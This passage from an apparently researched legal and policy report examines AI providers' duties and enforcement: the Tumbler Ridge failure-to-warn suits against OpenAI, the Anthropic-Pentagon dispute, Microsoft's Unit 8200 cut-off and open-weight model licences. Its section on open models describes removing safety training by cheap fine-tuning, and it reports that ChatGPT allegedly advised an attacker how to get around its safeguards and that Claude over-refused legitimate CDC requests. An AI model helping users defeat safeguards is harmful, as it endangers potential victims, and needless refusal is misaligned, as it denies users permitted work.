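O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today may be of limited help to the plaintiffs. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars them from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so that companies are not punished for fixing a problem. The old threshold doesn't clear OpenAI of negligence either, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, not on OpenAI's internal rules.

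### Tarasoff and the special relationship

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, even if they know it is coming. The main exception is for defendants who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The failure-to-warn claim depends on a California case about such a relationship, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

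Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that he needed to be confined, and they told the campus police. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. The court dismissed the claim against the campus police because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, and knowing about the threat did not by itself create a duty.

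According to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, 29 US states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit it and four do neither. A California statute limits the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

OpenAI first argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This is true but does not settle the question, because California courts have found special relationships outside psychotherapy. In 2018, for example, the state's Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students in the classroom. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argued in an October filing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting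 lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes both sides' filings.

Lior gives a better argument for extending the duty. A therapist who warns the police breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, and may lose both the patient's trust and the chance to treat them. AI companies owe their users much weaker confidentiality, and their terms say that staff may read conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, software had flagged the conversations and people had read them, so a court would not need to decide how closely OpenAI should have monitored its users.

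The most serious objection is that violence is hard to predict. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to do it, and a moderator has less training and has never met the user. A chatbot company may also have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent stories or say things in anger. A duty that works for a therapist with a few dozen patients could lead the company to report a very large number of harmless people to the police.

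The lack of a named target is another difficulty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a boy. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim against the county because there was no identifiable victim to warn. OpenAI can rely on this case unless the chat logs point to the school or to particular people. The plaintiffs can answer that they wanted OpenAI to tell the police, who would not have needed a victim's name to visit the user.

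A suit over a stalker fits *Tarasoff* more closely. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous but failed to warn the people he named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She says OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If a court extends the duty to AI companies, it may do so first in a case like hers, where the potential victim is identifiable.

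Extending *Tarasoff* seems to require more than a good policy argument. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court said that a plaintiff must first establish a special relationship or another recognised source of duty, and that policy considerations can only narrow that duty. The plaintiffs do not need a special relationship if they prove that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, because a company can be liable without one for a danger it helped create. The design claim could therefore succeed even if the failure-to-warn claim fails.

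### OpenAI's reply and the rulings so far

In September, OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases so that the plaintiffs could sue in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It argued that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also have a financial reason to keep the cases there, because British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

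The choice of court could decide the outcome, since Canadian courts have not clearly adopted *Tarasoff*. OpenAI wants to use the courts of a Canadian province, but that province has itself chosen to sue in California.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on their merits. It denied having a duty to warn and argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as speech, just as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument applies more directly to the design claim, which would hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT wrote, than to a claim that its staff failed to warn the police. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

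A version of the motion with fewer redactions became public on 7 December. In it, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI counts over 1,800 refusals in the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions to seek professional help. OpenAI also says that after the autumn 2025 updates the attacker complained about the newer model and planned to switch to another company's, and that usage of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* notes that *Mother Jones* had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the attacker how to get around its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because a model that refuses many prompts can still give harmful answers to others.

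The refusals don't help OpenAI much against the failure-to-warn claim. They suggest that ChatGPT often detected something wrong in what the attacker wrote, and the plaintiffs can ask why so many refusals did not lead to another review. Some of the 1,800 refusals may predate the June ban, so the total alone does not show what OpenAI missed afterwards.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the quoted conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, the federal statute that restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but the judge found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, providers could no longer cite the Act to justify staying silent about a threat.

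No judge appears to have ruled on the duty to warn itself. In a different lawsuit over a death linked to ChatGPT, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in spring 2026 to pause the case while similar ones went ahead in state court. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between suicide and violence against others. This suggests a ruling about one user's conversations may not settle other cases.

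### Florida's suit and proposed law

Florida is pursuing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that he would subpoena the company over the gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT. He has accused OpenAI of facilitating the attack. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in state court on 1 June, names the company and Altman as defendants. It appears to cover more than the shooting, since its first footnote cites OpenAI's page on parental controls.

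OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a separate suit that a woman brought over the same shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its position is harder to defend in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had read the user's conversations and banned the user.

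Uthmeier also wants a new law. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reported that it would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Because companies would be liable for what their chatbots do, they could not avoid liability by declining to read conversations, and they would have a reason to make their models refuse more requests. The law would do little about a user who planned an attack without the chatbot's help but mentioned it in a chat. Much would also depend on how the law defined taking part, since a chatbot can answer a question about a building's opening hours with no sign that the user plans a crime.

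### Canada's proposals

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). It would also require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

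A crisis protocol might mean showing a helpline number, alerting a relative or passing the conversation to an officer, so it does not necessarily create a duty to call the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told the Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends on how its details are worked out. The Bahraini newspaper البلاد reported in *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار مميت في مدرسة* (2026) that academics and lawyers also warned that legal gaps and slow implementation could undermine the bill.

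British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has proposed changes to the federal Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". A criminal penalty for executives would deter more than damages that the company pays. But an executive who could go to prison for failing to report one user would probably report far too many.

### The risk in looking

A duty that arises only when a company knows about a threat gives the company a reason to avoid learning about threats. The plaintiffs' best evidence against OpenAI exists because OpenAI scanned conversations and had people read them. A lawsuit against Google over a user's suicide likewise alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Plaintiffs would have far less evidence against a competitor that kept no chats and ran no classifiers. Liability for negligent undertaking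 adds to the problem, because a company that never promises to detect threats can't be held liable for breaking that promise.

This problem has come up before in American internet law. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review its users' posts, was not liable for a defamatory post it did not know about. In 1995 a New York state court held that Prodigy, which did moderate posts, could be liable as a publisher. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for their users' posts and for removing them in good faith.

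Lior thinks courts would probably not let AI companies benefit from wilful blindness when they have clear evidence that serious harm can occur. To do that, a court would have to hold that the company should have been looking, which is a much broader duty than acting on what its own staff had read. That duty would also push every provider towards scanning all conversations, including those of people who have paid for privacy.

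Liability for not warning the police can also lead a company to report too many users. Suppose that one unreported conversation in 100,000 leads to a killing for which a court awards $10 million. Each decision not to report costs the company $100 on average. If a report costs $30 in staff time, the company saves money by reporting every such conversation, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 users would have hurt nobody. The police and the reported users would bear the rest of the burden.

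Banks already behave somewhat like this. US law requires them to report suspicious transactions, penalises them for failing to, and protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, and probably filed many of them to protect themselves.

### What a statute could do

Lior suggests starting with a narrow duty tied to conversations that a company's software has already flagged. A statute could narrow it further by requiring that a trained person first read the conversation and conclude that the user seriously threatens someone's life. A novelist's murder scene would then normally not be reported to the police, even if the software flagged it.

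This narrow duty would still reward companies that don't look for threats. Lawmakers could offset this by protecting a provider from damages over an honest mistake only if it runs a reasonable system for detecting threats, employs trained reviewers and records why it did or did not call the police. A company that chose not to look would lose this protection, and a jury could find it liable. This would probably be safer than ordering companies to scan, which could turn every scan into a government search, though strong encouragement carries some of the same risk.

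To prevent mass reporting, the protection would have to cover decisions not to report as well as reports. A regulator could check random samples of both. It could withdraw the protection from a provider that had ignored serious threats, or from one that had sent the police hundreds of conversations with no real sign of danger. Reports could also go first to a unit that includes mental-health staff, which would decide whether to send an officer, a nurse or nobody.

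Under such a law, a family that lost someone because a careful reviewer misjudged a conversation could no longer sue, so lawmakers would need to consider a compensation fund, perhaps paid for by the providers. Companies could also easily evade the law if managers could overrule the reviewer. If the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, two reviewers wanted to call the police, so the statute would need to make the reviewer's conclusion binding or require managers to give written reasons for rejecting it. A company might then discourage its reviewers from recording that a threat was credible, so the regulator would need to read the conversations as well as the reviewers' notes.

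## When the customer is a government or a large company

A provider risks almost nothing by closing Larkfield's account. A government or a large company can take far more business elsewhere, and a government can also punish the provider.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic supplies through partner companies. Anthropic gave these users a looser usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons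 attack people without a human deciding to.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so both depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the software could not block a request.

Anthropic could learn of a breach only if somebody told it, and even asking questions counted against it. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The Pentagon later listed this among its reasons for distrusting the company, although chief executive Dario Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

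### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording for every AI contract in the department.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

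Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he might either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it as a security threat, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letters, dated 3 March, made Anthropic the first American company to receive the designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

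Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times the agreement's annual value, because other customers also work for the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

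### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Lin in California ruled for the company. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids.

Her reasoning rested largely on timing. The same limits had applied for two years while Anthropic earned high security clearances, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. Nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who had written its justification emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models through a backdoor.

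Lin also held that the designation violated the statute it was based on, section 3252 of title 10. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. It also requires officials to conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no record that they had considered any. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

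In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon.

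This case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person", not only an adversary, who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that neither the Act nor the Constitution barred Hegseth's decision. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither required a bad motive, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that criticised the ruling, had backed Anthropic in court.

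According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's November 2026 note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This can be consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, because the company still trains each new version. The government had told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly build its own policy views into one.

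Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the Act as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon thought unreasonable. If she is right about the majority's reading, a supplier that can enforce its usage policy against the military is at greater risk of receiving the label than one that can't.

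The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander cannot plan around software whose maker may object to a lawful order. Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. The argument justifies buying a different model, which Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon could do, but it does much less to justify telling an aircraft manufacturer's accountants to stop using Claude.

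In June the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). That month the government also used export controls, a different power, to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two strongest models. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, writing on 20 November, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

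Both decisions stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, but Lin's ruling sets aside the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties. Contractors may still avoid Anthropic to be safe. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors should consider whether to drop its products entirely.

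### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published parts of the contract and soon amended it after criticism. Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026, and the technology news site The Information reported its terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
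|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military and intelligence uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
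| Technical control | None after delivery | Cloud access only, with OpenAI's own safeguards and security-cleared staff | Google must help adjust safety settings at the government's request |

OpenAI's weapons clause prohibits only what law or policy already prohibits, and the Pentagon writes much of that policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That still leaves room for a loose interpretation of the existing rules. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he runs a rival company that had just lost the contract.

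OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud under OpenAI's own safeguards, which can block a request, whereas Anthropic handed over a model and relied on a promise. A weaker rule enforced by a filter may prevent more misuse than a stronger rule whose author cannot see how the model is used. The benefit depends on whether OpenAI's staff can recognise a forbidden use from fragments of classified work, and whether they would then cut off the Pentagon after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

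Google's reported contract gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that a surveillance programme is lawful, Google could apparently do little to enforce its usage policy against the programme.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has acted against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

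Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. They examined its business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but did not read what the unit had stored, because Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers forbade it. The records showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought, and they supported parts of the press reports.

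Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

A provider can see from a bill that a customer bought an unusual amount of storage and speech-processing software, but not whether the customer is using them for intercepted calls or a television archive. Microsoft needed the journalists to tell it what the purchases might be for. An earlier review, published that May, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft acknowledged then that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

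The sanction also came late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not confirm this. If the report is right, the cut-off pushed the surveillance to another provider, much as a ban does with a fraudster, although the unit lost some time and some AI tools.

Microsoft was in a stronger position than Anthropic because the Israeli government could cancel contracts but could not turn Microsoft's largest customers against the company. Microsoft faced more pressure from employees who opposed the contracts and had staged protests and occupied its offices.

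### Cutting off rivals

Companies can lose access for reasons that have little to do with safety. In June 2025, after the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a popular programming tool, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. He did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Claude soon returned to the product.

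In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing products. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models, including on dangerous prompts. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

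When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it still allowed tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour but stopped use that might help a rival write better software. Nobody alleged that OpenAI had harmed the public, so the cut-off protected Anthropic's business. It was also unusually easy to enforce, because OpenAI used accounts in its own name. A rule against competitors therefore affects companies that identify themselves more than those that hide. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude through thousands of fake accounts, kept returning after bans.

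American competition law mostly lets a company choose its customers, but a refusal to sell can be illegal if the seller has monopoly power and uses the refusal to preserve it. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the dominant ski operator in Aspen, which had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival. The court has since treated that case as near the outer limit of liability. Anthropic would probably be safe from such a claim, since OpenAI could use its own models and Windsurf could offer Google's.

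A provider would take a greater antitrust risk if it became dominant and cut off customers for also buying from a competitor. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper with a local monopoly that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a nearby radio station.

European law is stricter with dominant companies. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google might be abusing its dominant position by keeping another company's app off Android Auto, even though the app could operate without the platform. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp's business service. Both cases depend on dominance, and no model provider clearly has it while customers can choose among several strong models.

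A dominant provider that cuts off a rival could defend the decision as a safety measure. Regulators could test that defence by checking how the provider treats customers who do not compete with it. If it shut out the rival over lax age checks but kept selling to a toy company whose checks were equally lax, the safety rule would look like a pretext.

### Who can afford to enforce

The four disputes differ in what the provider could find out and in what enforcement could cost it.

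| Customer | How the provider learned of the use | Customer's alternative | Customer's power to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Mostly it couldn't; the dispute was over future uses | OpenAI within hours, though removing Claude could take six months | Very high |
| Unit 8200 | Journalists, then Microsoft's own records | Reportedly Amazon | Limited |
| Windsurf | Press reports of a takeover | Other models, which some users liked less | Low |
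| OpenAI | Anthropic did not explain publicly | Its own models | Low |

Revenue alone explains little about when providers enforce their policies against these customers. Anthropic gave up an agreement worth up to $200 million to keep its two limits, while Microsoft probably lost only a small part of its Israeli business. A provider can budget for losing one customer more easily than for losing the many others that customer may frighten away.

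Fear of retaliation can also discourage contractors from speaking out, even if nobody retaliates. The D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Publicity matters more for secret work than for ordinary business, because outsiders otherwise can't learn that a provider has objected.

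Large customers can also negotiate exemptions from the rules in advance. Claude Gov's looser policy legitimately let soldiers and spies do work that an ordinary account could not. Such exceptions can prevent needless refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude blocked some legitimate requests. But the same process lets a powerful buyer remove a rule meant to restrain it, and outsiders would not see the change in the published usage policies.

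If all providers insisted on the same limits, customers would find it harder to get looser ones by threatening to switch, but agreeing on those limits could violate antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies could argue that they were protecting the public and not their own income, but they would be making that argument to a government they had just refused to supply.

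## Open-weight models, where there is no account to close

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs its developer only once, unlike the Pentagon, which quarrelled with Anthropic partly because it wanted a steady supply of new models. The downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so the developer cannot see the prompts, close an account or keep logs for the police.

Larkfield could write its letters with an open-weight model on its own computer. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The chance that a provider catches Larkfield would then be zero, leaving only the risk of prosecution in the deterrence formula. Police who seized the computer might still find the letters, but they would have to identify Larkfield first.

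The largest open models are harder to run at home. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running that model, which has 816 billion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. Apple's previous 512 GB machine cost about $9,500. Many users therefore rent such a model from a hosting company, which can close their accounts. But Meta listed seven companies that sell API access to Muse Spark Open, so a customer banned by one could buy the identical model from any of the other six. Fireworks AI, one of the seven, has also advertised that it does not store prompts sent to open models by default, which would leave it little evidence of misuse.

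### Removing the safeguards

A provider that runs its own model can surround it with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who downloads a model gets only the model, so its safety training is the only protection left. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, quotes Meta's advice that developers should still add their own guardrails, which a fraudster will not do.

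Models learn to refuse harmful requests during training, and a user can undo this by training the model further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. Users who lack the skill to do this can download an already altered model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which has many labelled "uncensored".

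Henderson and Lemley knew of no reliable way to prevent such changes, though researchers are trying to make them harder. Another approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject. This could work for specialised knowledge, but it would not stop Larkfield, because a model uses the same skills to write honest and dishonest solicitor's letters.

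### What the licences forbid

Developers can still attach conditions to a download. The table compares the main licences. Several of the newest contain no rules on misuse.

| Models | Forbidden uses | What a user must pass on | Developer's remedy for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | A long list, including fraud, malware and military use | A copy of the licence | End the licence, after which the user must delete the model |
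| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | A separate list, and anything unlawful | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term | The same, and a right to restrict use remotely |
| gpt-oss | Anything unlawful | A copy of the Apache licence | None stated |
| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer | None | A copy of the Apache licence | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 | None | The MIT licence notice | None |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates a usage policy, much as a contract for a hosted model does. Only Meta can end the licence, and the courts of California have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* would forbid Larkfield's scheme as both fraud and the unlicensed practice of law. It also prohibits removing safety measures. Meta can't watch the model being used, so it depends on people to report violations and provides an email address for doing so.

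Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. They may use products that others have built with these models, but a programmer in Lyon who downloads a copy has no permission from Meta to use it for any purpose.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, still apply to the older Gemma models. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* lists the forbidden uses. Google reserves the right to restrict violators' use "remotely or otherwise". It could do this on a service it can reach, but downloaded weights do not contact Google and will run without an internet connection.

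Google dropped these restrictions for its newest open models. Its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the move to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use and grants irrevocable copyright permission. OpenAI had gone nearly as far in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) pairs the Apache licence with a usage policy whose only requirement is to comply with applicable law. OpenAI's terms therefore let a campaign manager write leaflets with gpt-oss but not with ChatGPT.

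Many Chinese open models also used the Apache 2.0 licence, as VentureBeat pointed out when gpt-oss was released. DeepSeek used to forbid certain uses of its models, including military ones, but it released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Zhipu released GLM-5 under the same licence in February 2026.

Meta now does both. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry group OpenUK, called this "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", as quoted in Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026). Two months later Meta released the much stronger Muse Spark Open under its own licence. Lambert lists the terms: a usage policy, a requirement to display "Built with Muse" on products, and a separate agreement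 for companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. The last two protect Meta's brand and income, not victims of fraud.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A software licence usually works because the developer owns the copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so even a stranger who finds the program on a file-sharing site needs the licence. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's weights, a stranger who finds them there needs no permission to copy them.

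Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. A developer chooses the data and the training method, which they compare to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes procedures and systems, and weights are close to being a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A claim that the weights are a compilation of the training data would be weak, because collecting most of the public web involves little of the creative selection required, and a model seldom resembles the data closely enough to count as a copy of it.

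The opposing argument compares weights to ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although hardly anyone can read it. People who download a model also copy the whole file exactly, whereas many defendants who won software cases had copied only functional parts. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer writes the source code, which is then translated into object code, but nobody writes weights that way. A developer might reply that its staff make thousands of deliberate choices during training. Those choices do take effort, but American copyright rewards creative expression, not effort.

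Other countries may decide differently. British law has protected some computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, although the government has considered ending that protection.

No court appears to have ruled on who owns a model's weights, and the closest decisions since 2025 concern other questions. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author. This supports Henderson and Lemley, but the case concerned a picture, and the applicant had named a machine as its sole author. In November 2025 the English High Court found in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. The same month, a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. If other courts follow Munich, songwriters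 might be able to force a download site to remove a model even if its developer could not.

Even a copyright in the weights might not let a developer sue over fraud. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are ordinary promises. Only breaking a condition infringes copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a ban on using bots in a video game was a covenant, because breaking it did not involve any right that copyright protects. A promise not to defraud pensioners looks similar. Meta would probably have to end Larkfield's licence first and then sue over any later copying.

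That leaves contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If a student accepts Meta's licence, downloads Llama 4 and gives a copy to Larkfield, only the student has made promises to Meta. To reach people like Larkfield, Meta treats anyone who uses the model as having accepted the licence, and Google applies its terms to Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". American courts seldom enforce terms against people who never saw them, but they might enforce Meta's against Larkfield if it received the licence along with the weights, as Meta requires, and read it before using the model. Courts have sometimes held that restrictions on a piece of software bind people who later obtain it, though Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps providers where there is no property for the restriction to attach to.

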